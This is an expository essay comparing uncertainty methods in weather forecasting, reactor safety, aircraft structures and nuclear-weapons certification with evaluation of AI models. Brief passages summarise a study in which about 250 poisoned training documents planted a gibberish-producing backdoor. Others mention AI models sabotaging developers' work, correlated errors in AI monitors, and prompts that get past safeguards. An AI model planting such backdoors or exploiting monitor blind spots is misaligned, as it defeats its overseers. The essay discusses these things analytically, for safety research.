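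A forecaster would need to watch both pretraining loss and capability indexes, because progress on each has sped up without the other. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the group's capability index rose 90 per cent faster from April 2024. OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat at the time. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's showed a break in early 2026 to match the one in loss. METR researchers suggest, as a hypothesis, that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, so abilities can improve without much change in loss.

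### Similarity between networks of different sizes

Neural network training has something close to a similarity law. A unit in a layer of width $n$ adds up $n$ products. Under Adam, the most widely used family of training rules, every weight moves by roughly the same amount at each step, the step size $\eta$, and these moves tend to push the sum in the same direction. One step can therefore change the sum by an amount proportional to $n\eta$. If a developer doubles the width without changing $\eta$, the network's internal values change twice as fast and training may become unstable. Keeping $n\eta$ constant avoids this, much as keeping the Reynolds number constant preserves the pattern of a flow. If 0.008 is the best step size for layers of width 256, then 0.00025 should suit layers of width 8,192.

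Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues derived a full set of such rules from the mathematics of training. In 2022 they tuned the settings of a model with 40 million weights, used them to train one with 6.7 billion, and got better results than OpenAI had published for a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took about 7 per cent as much computation as the final training run. In 2025 Nolan Dey and colleagues extended the approach to networks with more layers.

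Shikai Qiu and colleagues (2025) found an even closer parallel with fluids. They trained networks of several sizes, each on an amount of data suited to its size, and divided each loss curve by its own final values. The rescaled curves lay on top of one another, differing less than repeated runs of a single network with different seeds. Engineers look for the same kind of collapse to check that they have found the right dimensionless numbers.

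These results are about stable training and average loss. No one has derived a comparable law for whether a model will deceive its users or help someone make a weapon, and researchers don't know which quantities would have to match between the small model and the large one. The number of weights alone doesn't determine such behaviour, since the content of the data and the later training can change it while the size stays the same.

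An experiment by Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues (2025) shows how easily one can choose the wrong quantity to extrapolate from. They hid documents in the training data that taught a model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The attack's success depended on the number of bad documents rather than their share of the training data. A safety case based on their share would have predicted that the largest model needed more than 20 times as many bad documents as the smallest, which would have greatly overstated the effort an attacker needed.

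Developers can also run the equivalent of counterpart tests, since they often train models of different sizes by the same method. Turner and colleagues produced the broad misalignment described earlier in models as small as half a billion weights. An effect found at every size tested is more likely to be a problem in the next size up. A steady trend is weaker evidence, because it can reverse. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of whether it won. OpenAI's 2023 report shows accuracy on this task falling as its models grew, until GPT-4 got almost every question right. That reversal was an improvement, but a trend towards safer behaviour could reverse too.

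Developers can test the full-size model directly once they have trained it, so they rely on small models mainly for earlier decisions, such as whether to start the training run and how securely to guard the weights during it.

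## What ensembles of runs can show

Weather forecasters use the spread of an ensemble to judge how much to trust a forecast. Reactor engineers do something similar with simulated accidents, and people who study neural networks can repeat training or ask a model the same question many times. In each case the runs differ only in what somebody chose to vary, which limits what their agreement can prove.

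### Fifty-one forecasts of the same fortnight

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run ensembles since 1992. Its physics-based ensemble has 51 members. One starts from the best estimate of the atmosphere's present state, and the other 50 start from altered versions of it. All run 15 days ahead on a grid of about 9 kilometres.

The choice of alterations matters. According to ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), the program describes the atmosphere with about a billion numbers, so 50 random alterations could easily miss the few patterns of error that grow fast. The forecasts would then stay close together, and a forecaster would wrongly conclude that the weather was predictable. ECMWF therefore combines two methods. It repeats its estimate of the present state 50 times, each time adding random errors to the measurements. It also calculates which patterns of error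 would grow most over the next 48 hours and adds random mixtures of those patterns.

The program's closure models for clouds, turbulence and other processes are uncertain too, so ECMWF varies 27 of their elements at random during each forecast.

Forecasters then calculate probabilities by counting ensemble members. If 15 of the 50 altered forecasts have gusts above 100 kilometres per hour at an airport on Thursday, the forecast probability is 30 per cent. That number alone describes only the program. It becomes useful to the airport if, over many forecasts of 30 per cent, such gusts occur about 30 per cent of the time. The meteorologist Rodwell explains that in a reliable system, the real weather behaves like one more member of the ensemble.

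### Checking the spread against the weather

To test whether an ensemble is wide enough, forecasters can sort its 50 forecasts of tomorrow's temperature from lowest to highest. The sorted forecasts leave 51 slots for the measured temperature: one below them all, one above them all and 49 in between. If the real weather behaves like another member of the ensemble, the measurement is equally likely to land in each slot, so it should fall outside the ensemble 2 times in 51, or 3.9 per cent of the time. If it falls outside much more often, the ensemble is too narrow.

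Another check compares the ensemble's spread, the standard deviation of its members, with the typical error of their average. Over many days the two should match. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, point out that this match is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose an ensemble has a spread of 2 degrees every day, while the typical error is 1 degree on half the days and 2.65 degrees on the rest. The overall root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{(1^2 + 2.65^2)/2} = 2$ degrees, so the ensemble passes the check even though its spread doesn't show which days are likely to have larger errors.

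Haiden and colleagues sort forecasts into groups by their spread and calculate the actual error in each group. The spread is only a moderate guide to the error one day ahead, but six days ahead it tracks changes in the error well from day to day and place to place. The checks also show that ECMWF's spread for temperature about 1.5 kilometres up was too small in the winter of 2024–25, and that the shortfall was larger than in the previous two winters.

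### Fifty-nine runs of a reactor accident

Large pipe breaks in power reactors are too rare to provide that many outcomes, so reactor analysts use ensembles differently. For a long time they avoided the question of probability by running the program once with a pessimistic value for every important input. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book published by Spain's nuclear regulator, notes that this often works but can fail. The equations are so nonlinear that combining the worst value of every input does not always produce the worst accident.

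In a best-estimate-plus-uncertainty analysis, engineers use their most realistic program and vary its inputs. They usually begin by searching for the break size and position that produce the highest temperature, and for the most damaging single failure of a safety system. They hold these fixed and assign a probability distribution to each remaining uncertain input, such as the heat from radioactive decay or a coefficient in a closure model. For each run, they draw a random value for each of these inputs from its distribution, simulate the accident and record the highest temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel. The traditional US limit for this temperature is 1,204 °C.

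Each run may take hours, so the engineers want to know how few will do. The usual answer comes from work that the American statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. Let $T_{95}$ be the temperature that 95 per cent of all possible runs would stay below. Nobody knows its value, but any one run has a probability of 0.95 of staying below it, and $n$ independent runs all stay below it with probability $0.95^n$. In every other case, the hottest run reaches at least $T_{95}$. For the engineers to be 95 per cent confident of this, they need

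$$1 - 0.95^n \ge 0.95.$$

With 58 runs the left-hand side is 0.949, and with 59 it is 0.952, so 59 runs are enough. If the hottest of them reaches 1,080 °C, the engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of all possible runs would stay below 1,080 °C. The number 59 does not depend on the shape of the distributions or on how many inputs are uncertain.

The hottest of 59 runs can be an extreme case, and it varies a good deal from one set of runs to the next. An analyst who wants a steadier figure can use the second-highest temperature, which reaches $T_{95}$ only if at least two runs do. This requires

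$$1 - 0.95^n - n(0.05)(0.95)^{n-1} \ge 0.95,$$

which first holds at $n = 93$. On average, the highest of 59 runs exceeds 98.3 per cent of all possible runs, and the second-highest of 93 exceeds 97.9 per cent. The extra 34 runs therefore usually give a slightly lower temperature for the same guarantee.

Regulators also limit other quantities, such as how much of the cladding may oxidise. Mendizábal Sanz describes how to treat several limits as one by dividing each result by its limit and keeping the largest ratio from each run. If that ratio is below 1 in all 59 runs, the guarantee covers all the limits together.

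### What "95/95" leaves out

Engineers call this result "95/95" because up to 5 per cent of possible runs may exceed the calculated temperature, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the 59 runs happened to be unusually mild. Neither figure gives the probability that the reactor is safe. The analysis assumes that the pipe has already broken, so it does not include the low probability of a break.

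The chance of passing by luck grows if engineers try again after a bad result. Suppose exactly 5 per cent of possible runs exceed the limit. A set of 59 runs will include none of them, and so pass, 4.85 per cent of the time. If the engineers discard a failed set and run one more, their overall chance of passing rises to about 9.5 per cent. They need to fix the number of runs in advance and report every set.

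The guarantee also depends on the input distributions. If the analysts think they know a heat-transfer coefficient to within 10 per cent when the true uncertainty is 30 per cent, the 59 runs will be too similar, and the results will not show the error.

The largest gap is model error. Mendizábal Sanz writes the true result as

$$Y_{\text{true}} = M(X, C) + D(X),$$

where $M$ is the program, $X$ and $C$ are its inputs and adjustable parameters, and $D$ is the model error. The sampling varies $X$ and $C$. If the program predicts temperatures 150 degrees too low for this accident, then a hottest run of 1,080 °C corresponds to 1,230 °C in the plant, which is above the limit. Ten thousand runs would produce the same false assurance as 59, only with more confidence. The analysts have to estimate $D$ from experiments and allow for it separately.

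The National Academies' review made a related criticism of the nuclear weapons laboratories, which had concentrated on how much their programs' results changed when the inputs changed. The laboratories often assumed, without saying so, that a program with imperfect physics would still get the size of those changes right.

### Errors that every member shares

International exercises have shown that the results depend heavily on who does the analysis. In the 2000s the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency organised one called BEMUSE. In an early phase, the groups analysed a test at LOFT, a small experimental reactor in Idaho, and most of their uncertainty ranges contained the measured peak temperature. In a later phase, reported in 2009, 14 groups analysed a hypothetical large pipe break at Zion, a full-size American power plant, most of them using Wilks' method. The 14 ranges for the peak temperature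 had only about 15 degrees in common, so at least one range was wrong unless the true temperature lay within those 15 degrees.

Some of the groups used the same program and still disagreed, because they described the plant differently and chose different distributions for the inputs. In a follow-up exercise, PREMIUM, groups inferred those distributions from a German experiment on the reflooding of hot fuel. Their predicted ranges generally covered that experiment's measurements, but several did not cover the measurements from a French experiment with a different arrangement of heated rods.

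ECMWF's user guide *Medium Range Ensemble* states that all members of the ensemble have an identical model structure, so a process missing from one forecast is missing from all 51. Comparing different programs can therefore reveal errors that no single program's ensemble would show. But agreement between different programs may mean less than it seems to, because their developers borrow methods from one another and fit their formulas to the same experiments.

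A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose $n$ models have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation $\rho$. Averaging the models reduces the error as much as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent models would. With a correlation of 0.25, a hundred models are worth 3.9 independent ones, and no number of models can be worth more than 4.

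Climate scientists have studied this closely because they cannot wait a century to check a forecast. In 2013, Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman built a family tree of climate models and found that models with shared code gave similar results, even when they came from different institutions. Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated in 2011 that 24 leading models were equivalent to only about 7.5 to 9 independent ones. An average correlation of 0.09 would have that effect under the formula above. A scientist who treated the 24 models as independent would be far too confident in any result they agreed on.

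### When a second device helps

The National Academies use two hypothetical cases to show why shared errors matter. In one, loose manufacturing makes each device slightly different, and testing shows that 10 per cent of them fail. In the other, the devices are practically identical, but the designers do not know a material's exact properties. They are 90 per cent confident that every device works, which leaves a 10 per cent chance that every device fails.

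A single device has a 90 per cent chance of working in both cases. With two devices, the chance that at least one works rises to 99 per cent in the first case, because both fail $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ of the time. In the second case, it stays at 90 per cent however many devices there are.

If the devices are identical, one realistic test shows whether all of them work, but if they vary, one success is weak evidence about the next device, and the user needs many tests to estimate the failure rate.

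Runs in an ensemble can differ because of variation, meaning real differences between cases, or ignorance, meaning a lack of knowledge that affects all cases alike. Mixing the two in one ensemble hides the difference, because either could make 10 per cent of the runs fail. In a reactor analysis, small differences between fuel rods are variation, while an uncertain coefficient in a closure model is ignorance, because any error in it applies to every reactor of that design.

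Analysts can separate lack of knowledge from real variation with nested sampling. They draw one set of values for the unknown quantities, hold it fixed while they sample the quantities that really vary, record the failure rate, and then repeat the process with another set. For the varying devices, every repetition gives a failure rate near 10 per cent, while for the identical devices, nine repetitions in ten give zero and the tenth gives 100 per cent. The number of runs rises steeply, since 59 repetitions of 59 runs come to 3,481.

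### A neural network trained to disagree with itself

Neural networks can produce weather ensembles as good as those from physics programs, although the early neural ensembles had too little spread. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) attribute this to training the networks to minimise squared error. If a network cannot predict whether a storm will hit Brest or Bordeaux, it can minimise its expected squared error by forecasting a weak storm covering both. Training several networks this way does not solve the problem, because they all learn to average the possible outcomes.

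ECMWF's network ensemble, AIFS ENS, uses one network with 229 million weights and adds random noise inside it. During training, the software ran two copies from the same starting state with independent noise, and scored their forecasts $x_1$ and $x_2$ against the real value $y$. Apart from a small adjustment that keeps the training stable, the score to be minimised was

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|x_1 - y| + |x_2 - y|\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}|x_1 - x_2|.$$

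The score is zero if the real value lies between the two forecasts, and otherwise it is the distance from the real value to the nearer forecast. If the temperature turns out to be 10 degrees, forecasts of 8 and 12 score 0, while forecasts of 8 and 9 score 1. The two forecasts come from copies of the network with the same weights and independent noise, so the network cannot ensure a score of zero by making one forecast absurdly high and the other absurdly low. Wild forecasts would land on the same side about half the time and score very badly. Forecasts that are too alike also often miss on the same side, so the best average score comes from forecasts that vary as much as the weather does.

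In use, every member of the ensemble has the same weights, and the members differ only in their starting states and noise, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*. The system went into daily operation on 1 July 2025 with 51 members. ECMWF (2025) reported at the launch that it was more than ten times as fast as the physics-based system and used about a thousandth of the energy. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that its medium-range errors are typically 5 to 15 per cent smaller for most quantities. It places tropical cyclones more accurately but tends to make them too weak.

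Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, reported that, when checked against the weather, the network's spread was too large for a range of quantities above the surface. This was probably because ECMWF had started the network from the same altered states as the physics program, and those alterations were too large for a system with smaller errors. Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, found that the network's spread matched its temperature errors near the ground more closely than the physics program's did.

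Both ensembles forecast wind badly. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared them with measurements at 9,246 weather stations in the autumn of 2025. The measured wind fell outside each ensemble's range far too often, and more often for the network. Overall, both were less accurate than a forecast based on each station's last 50 measurements. Part of the network's disadvantage may come from its coarser grid, about 30 kilometres compared with 9. Kocsis and Baran then adjusted each ensemble's average and spread using its errors over the previous 60 days. This removed most of the fault, made both ensembles better than the simple forecast for up to 11 days ahead, and nearly closed the gap between them.

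Outcomes also show when a network needs replacing. Haiden and colleagues found that the lead of machine-learning forecasts over physics-based ones tends to shrink unless developers retrain the networks on recent data. Changes to the physics-based system can also make a network less accurate, because the network still gets its starting state from that system. When ECMWF prepared a new version of the system, the existing network performed worse with its data, so ECMWF upgraded both on the same day, 12 May 2026. The new network was trained on data from the new system, using a score that evaluates large and small weather patterns separately. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model with proper score* (2025) had tested this method.

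ECMWF issues these forecasts four times a day, and each can be checked against the actual weather within 15 days. The runs in an ensemble that has not been checked this way can all agree and still be wrong, as in the cyclone experiment described earlier, where networks with different seeds and starting states all failed to predict Hurricane Lee's rapid strengthening.

### Three ensembles of language models

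A tester can make an ensemble from a language model in several ways, and they answer different questions.

| Ensemble | What varies | What all members share |
|---|---|---|
| Many replies from one frozen model | The random choice of tokens | The weights, and so everything the model learned |
| One training recipe repeated with new seeds | The initial weights and the order of the data | The data, the architecture and the training method |
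| Models from different developers | Most of the developers' choices | Much of the public text and many training methods |

Sampling many replies to a prompt measures how often a model does something in response. This matters for safety because users can try again. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in 100 attempts, someone who asks 10 times has a 9.6 per cent chance of getting one, and someone who asks 100 times has a 63 per cent chance. The calculation is the same as for the two devices, except that repetition now helps the attacker.

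Disagreement between replies can also reveal some errors. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen and colleagues asked models the same factual question several times and grouped the answers by meaning. When a model invented an answer, its replies tended to differ. In about 79 per cent of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, their measure of this variation rated the wrong one as less certain. But as they acknowledged, the measure cannot detect an error that the model has learned and repeats every time, so asking more times would not help.

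### Training again with another seed

Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much a network's behaviour depends on chance. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues, mostly at Google, called a training process underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. In one experiment they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. Accuracy typically varied by about a tenth of a percentage point on ordinary test pictures, but by more than two points on pictures the researchers had coarsely pixelated. Networks for diagnosing diabetic eye disease likewise did equally well on familiar images but differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

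Versions of the same language model can score alike on a standard test and still behave very differently on other inputs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned Google's pretrained BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. The researchers then tried pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. A developer who trained one version and looked only at its standard score could not tell how well it would handle such pairs.

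More recent studies have repeated the pretraining as well. In *PolyPythias* (2025), Oskar van der Wal and colleagues added 45 training runs to an existing family of language models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training generally followed a very similar course whatever the seed, which suggests that a single run is usually representative. But a few runs were outliers, which the researchers could recognise only by comparing them with the others.

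Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues (2025) found less reassuring results for particular abilities. On some tasks, models trained with different seeds fell into two groups, those that had acquired the ability and those that had not. The share that succeeded changed gradually as the models grew, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump. Averaging over seeds would also mislead, because if half the runs score 90 per cent and half score 10, the average is 50, which is far from every run's score.

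### Different models, same mistakes

Developers increasingly use one language model to check the work of another. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 per cent of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1 per cent. But if half of each model's errors fall on the same questions, both are wrong on 5 per cent, and the second model adds much less protection than it appears to.

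In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

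Shashwat Goel, Joschka Strüber and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, and that a model acting as a judge tended to favour answers from models similar to itself. Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since good models would then all be marked wrong for the same correct answer. Such mistakes would not explain the judges' preference, however. A developer who relies on a second model to catch dangerous outputs should measure how often the two models fail on the same cases, not only how often each fails separately.

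### A model that developers train only once

Developers usually train their largest models only once, and one run gives very little evidence of how often the same training recipe would produce a faulty model. If 1 run in 20 would produce a model with a hidden fault, a developer who trains once has a 95 per cent chance of getting a model without the fault and never learning about the risk. By Wilks' formula, the developer would need 59 fault-free runs to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 run in 20 produces the fault.

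For many safety claims this matters less than it might seem, because the developer can test the finished model directly. The seed is a source of variation before training, but once the weights are fixed, the remaining uncertainty is about one particular network. Every copy has the same faults, so a prompt that gets past one copy's safeguards will tend to work on millions of others. As with the identical devices, running more copies gives no protection, but testing one copy can reveal a fault that all of them share.

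The lack of an ensemble becomes a serious problem when a developer uses evidence from one training run to support claims about another. For example, they might argue in a safety case that a training method makes models honest, because the last model trained that way was honest. That evidence comes from a single run, and the next model will have a new seed and probably new data.

Instead of repeating the full training of a large model, developers can repeat the whole training on small models, as van der Wal and colleagues did, and look for behaviour that varies with the seed, although the largest models may vary in other ways. They can also repeat only the later stages of training on the full-size model, which usually takes less computation than pretraining. This revealed large differences among the hundred versions of BERT, but it misses any differences that another pretraining run would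 have produced, because all the versions start from the same pretrained weights.

A developer can also check an ensemble of models as forecasters do, if the right answers eventually become known. For questions of fact or pieces of code, the developer can count how often the models are wrong when nine out of ten agree, and correct the stated confidence accordingly. But attempts by a model to sabotage its developer's work are rare and may go unnoticed, so there are few outcomes to count. If ten models agree that a piece of code contains no sabotage, the developer cannot work out from past cases how often such a verdict is wrong.

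## How engineers set margins against failure

An ensemble of runs can show how far a result is likely to stray from the best estimate, but engineers still have to decide how far to keep that estimate from the point of failure. For airliners, regulators long ago set this margin with a single factor of 1.5. The strength rules in EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads* define the limit load as the greatest load that the designers expect in service, and the ultimate load as 1.5 times that. The structure must bear the limit load without harmful permanent bending and hold the ultimate load for at least three seconds without breaking. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) contains the same factor.

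Aircraft makers cannot test every combination of loads, so EASA expects calculation to supply much of the evidence. It accepts calculation alone only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for similar structures. A maker with a new kind of wing normally has to test it up to the ultimate load.

### The A380 wing

Airbus ran such a test in Toulouse in February 2006 on the A380, the world's largest airliner, using a complete airframe that engineers had been loading since late 2004. They were aiming for 1.5 times the limit load, but the wing broke between the inboard and outboard engines after bending 7.4 metres. FlightGlobal reported at the time that it broke at between 1.45 and 1.5 times the limit load. FlightGlobal's *Airbus to reinforce part of A380 wing after March static test rupture*, whose headline misdates the test, gives the figure as 1.45.

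Alain Garcia, who ran engineering at Airbus, pointed out that the wing had come within 3 per cent of the target, and took this as a sign that the company's computer model of the structure was accurate. The model had predicted that the wing would only just reach the target of 1.5, because Airbus had cut as much weight as the rule allowed. The model had therefore slightly overestimated the wing's strength, and the design had no spare margin to cover the error.

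Airbus did not repeat the test. In March Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of its majority owner EADS, told reporters there was enough evidence that the wing was good, according to Flight International. The engineers planned to correct their model with measurements from the broken wing, then use it to show that production wings were strong enough. Garcia had expected to make "essentially no modifications", but the journalist Max Kingsley-Jones later reported that Airbus was adding a strengthening package to wings it had already built and redesigning parts for later ones. The company's head of A380 wing engineering said EASA had reviewed the analysis and "has approved our approach", and that formal approval would follow in the certification documents.

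Under EASA's guidance, if a structure fails below the ultimate load, the maker must investigate the cause, which may lead to a corrected model, a partial redesign or both. Whether the maker must test again depends on how well the engineers understand the failure and how far the test supports the corrected analysis. EASA certified the A380 on 12 December 2006, after more than 800 meetings and work on more than 1,500 documents, AIN (2007) reports. EASA's *Agency certifies worlds largest airliner A380* does not mention the wing, so the public account comes mainly from Airbus, which says it broke one wing and then used calculations to show that a stronger version would hold.

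### Where the factor of 1.5 came from

*The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, traces the safety factor of 1.5 to the US Army Air Corps. In the early 1920s American designers used a nominal factor of 2. The Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for tails, and made it a formal design requirement in March 1934. Nobody had derived the number, but by then people had noticed that aircraft whose designs implied a factor of about 1.5 were flying safely.

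The Air Corps had already adopted the 1.5 safety factor for tails when it began using the aluminium alloy often credited as the factor's source. That alloy's breaking strength is about 1.5 times the stress at which it starts to deform permanently, but in other aircraft materials of the period the ratio ranged from 1.25 to 1.85.

According to Zipay and colleagues, all NASA engineers, the factor of safety allows only for loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. It does not allow for mistakes in the analysis, poor design, weak batches of metal or badly drilled holes. Zipay and colleagues regard it as luck if the factor saves an aircraft with a misdrilled hole. Engineers have to control each of these defects and mistakes separately, for example by testing samples of an alloy and designing to a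 strength that nearly all of them exceed.

The factor therefore covers ignorance about what the weather and the crew will do to the aircraft. In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled over after an engine failure and fell about 30,000 feet in less than two and a half minutes. The aircraft survived loads of up to 5 times the force of gravity. In 1966 a gust far beyond the design limit broke up a BOAC Boeing 707 over Japan.

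Spacecraft designers often use a safety factor of 1.4 instead of 1.5, a change that would save about 4 per cent of the structural weight in an aircraft. Zipay and colleagues illustrate the added risk with a simple model, which assumes that loads follow a bell curve centred on zero, that the limit load lies 3 standard deviations out, and that every structure breaks at exactly its ultimate load. In this model, a load exceeds the strength about once in 290,000 times with a factor of 1.5, and about once in 75,000 with 1.4. NASA partly offsets this added risk by adjusting a launcher's flight software on launch day to keep the loads down.

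Some spacecraft engineers have used a safety factor of 2 as a reason not to test a part. Zipay and colleagues reject this, because a large factor doesn't help if the engineer has misunderstood how the load travels through the structure.

### Margins for warheads that nobody can explode

Aircraft designers could settle on a safety factor of 1.5 because they had thousands of aircraft to learn from. The US weapons laboratories have had no new nuclear tests since 1992, and most of the old ones measured only broad results such as the total energy released. In 2001 the Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories began to develop a common method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). Their weapons directors, Bruce Goodwin and Ray Juzaitis, described it in 2003 in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*.

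Experts first draw up a "watch list" of the things that must go right in an explosion. For example, the first stage of the warhead must release enough energy to set off the second. For each item they choose a quantity to track, estimate its value in the weapon, and estimate the threshold, the value it must exceed for the weapon to work. The National Academies define the margin as the distance between the two best estimates,

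$$M = V - T,$$

where $V$ is the expected value at the low end of the operating range and $T$ is the threshold. The uncertainty $U$ is the sum of two amounts: how far the true value might lie below $V$, and how far the true threshold might lie above $T$. If $M$ is greater than $U$, the weapon should pass even when both estimates are wrong by that much.

*Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005) uses a simpler case, the spark in a petrol engine, as its main example. A strong spark and a barely sufficient one release almost the same energy from the fuel, but a slightly weaker spark fails to light it. This sudden drop in the energy released is a cliff, like those in a warhead's performance. Near a cliff, a small change in the input can cause a disproportionately large change in the output. Ordinary error analysis assumes that changes are proportionate,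 so engineers instead measure how far the spark stays from the cliff.

Suppose the ignition system delivers 50 millijoules and the fuel needs 20, so the margin $M$ is 30. A worn plug or weak battery could reduce the spark by 8 millijoules, and a cold engine or thin fuel mixture could raise the requirement by 4. The uncertainty $U$ is then 12, and the ratio $M/U$ is 2.5. In the worst case allowed for, the system delivers 42 millijoules and the fuel needs 24.

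The ratio is especially useful for tracking a machine as it ages. If the spark weakens by 3 millijoules a year, after six years the margin falls to 12 millijoules and the ratio to 1, so the owner should replace the plugs well before then. The National Academies describe using the same reasoning to decide when to replace a warhead's gas bottle. It also applies to plutonium, which damages itself as it decays. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reported in 2026 that tests before 2010 found no ageing that mattered to performance, but that some effects have appeared since. Weapons differ in how much they can age before they lose too much margin.

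The same engine can get quite different scores, depending on how the margin is defined and how the uncertainties are combined. Eardley and colleagues, in an earlier JASON report, subtract $U$ first and call the remainder the margin, which gives $(30-12)/12 = 1.5$. Raboin (2013), in *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship*, a guide for newcomers at Livermore, treats the two uncertainties as independent and combines them as $\sqrt{8^2+4^2} = 8.9$, which gives $30/8.9 = 3.4$. Raboin counts a ratio above 3 as high confidence and one below 2 as lower confidence. The figures below all use the National Academies' definition of the margin.

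### How large a ratio is enough

The margin engineers need depends partly on the consequences of failure. A helicopter's engine, for example, needs to be more reliable than a car's. The margin also depends on how often extreme deviations happen.

If the deviations follow a bell curve and $U$ is one standard deviation, a system with a ratio of 3 fails about once in 740 times. Eardley and colleagues, in whose terms this is a ratio of 2, call it more than 99.8 per cent assurance. But some quantities follow curves with much longer tails, such as the Lorentzian, which has a similar hump in the middle but produces extreme values far more often. If $U$ is set so that 68 per cent of values lie within it on both curves, a system with a ratio of 3 fails about once in 18 times under the Lorentzian. To match the bell curve's reliability, the designer would need a ratio of about 128.

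Eardley and colleagues describe a long tail, in everyday terms, as the chance that something is "broken". If 1 engine in 100 has a loose lead and produces no spark, at least 1 per cent of engines will fail, whatever the ratio in the others, and a more powerful coil will not change that. Aircraft makers have reduced such failures in critical systems to very low levels through redundancy, cautious design and long experience.

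The weapons laboratories have too few tests to measure the tails. They usually intend $U$ to enclose every possible value, and ask for $M$ to be well above $U$ in case it does not. The National Academies note that it may be difficult to show that such limits enclose every value.

Adding margin can also add uncertainty, because a changed design is less like the designs that people have tested. Suppose a new coil raises the spark from 50 to 60 millijoules, but engineers have little experience with it, so the spark might fall 16 millijoules short instead of 8. The margin rises from 30 to 40, and the uncertainty $U$ rises from 12 to 20. The ratio of margin to uncertainty falls from 2.5 to 2, so by this measure the stronger coil has made the engine less trustworthy. Some testing of the coil would probably reduce $U$ enough to reverse that.

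### Criticisms of the warhead method

Reviewers have mostly approved of QMU. The National Academies called it sound and valuable, and Eardley and colleagues describe a case in which designers changed a weapon because one component had an unsatisfactory ratio of margin to uncertainty. The reviewers' criticisms are about how much can be concluded from the numbers.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the 2003 paper requires the margin to exceed the uncertainty, $U$, "significantly" but never defines the word. Livermore calculated a single ratio for an important way a weapon might fail. Los Alamos preferred not to, partly because its customers might think the method was more formal than it was. Three years later, the National Academies found that the laboratories still had no common rule on whether $U$ meant one standard deviation or two.

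The watch list is a more serious weakness, because engineers can calculate a ratio only for a failure that somebody has thought of. The National Academies judged the lists incomplete. According to Eardley and colleagues, laboratory staff had found that simulations become chaotic as the settings approach a cliff, which can help to locate it. But this works only for cliffs that arise from physics the program includes.

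The ratios also do not combine into a single probability that the weapon will work. If a weapon had to pass ten independent checkpoints and had a 99 per cent chance at each, it would work about 90 per cent of the time. The laboratories do not attempt this calculation, and an advisory council told the government that it had seen no method for doing so, even in principle. The US military nevertheless needs a reliability figure for each weapon. Raboin explains that there are too few tests to measure the reliability of the nuclear explosive part, so the laboratories assert that it is 1.

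Experts decide what goes on the list, where many of the thresholds lie and how large the uncertainties are. Eardley and colleagues suggest checking the experts by counting how often nuclear tests surprised them, either by failing unexpectedly or by producing an unplanned nuclear explosion. Informal conversations at the laboratories suggested about 24 surprises in nearly 1,200 tests, or 2 per cent. Eardley and colleagues contrast this with the Space Shuttle, for which NASA had once put the chance of a fatal crash at 1 in 100,000. Two shuttles were lost in little more than a hundred flights. A count of surprises is crude, but it includes mistakes that the experts would never have put on a list.

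### What could carry a margin in a neural network

Raboin advises engineers to calculate the margin using a quantity that people can measure and that is closely tied both to the cause of failure and to what the system is supposed to do. These criteria are also a good test for quantities used for AI. For a metal part that might snap, stress is usually a better choice than the load applied to the part, because strength is a property of the material and is measured in units of stress. Engineers should also calculate the margin under the worst conditions the system will meet, such as the coldest temperature.

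A certified robustness radius is a margin in input space, measured from one input to the nearest point where the network's decision could change. That point is often very close to the input. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published a picture of a panda that a network had labelled correctly. After they altered each colour value by about one brightness level out of 255, the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

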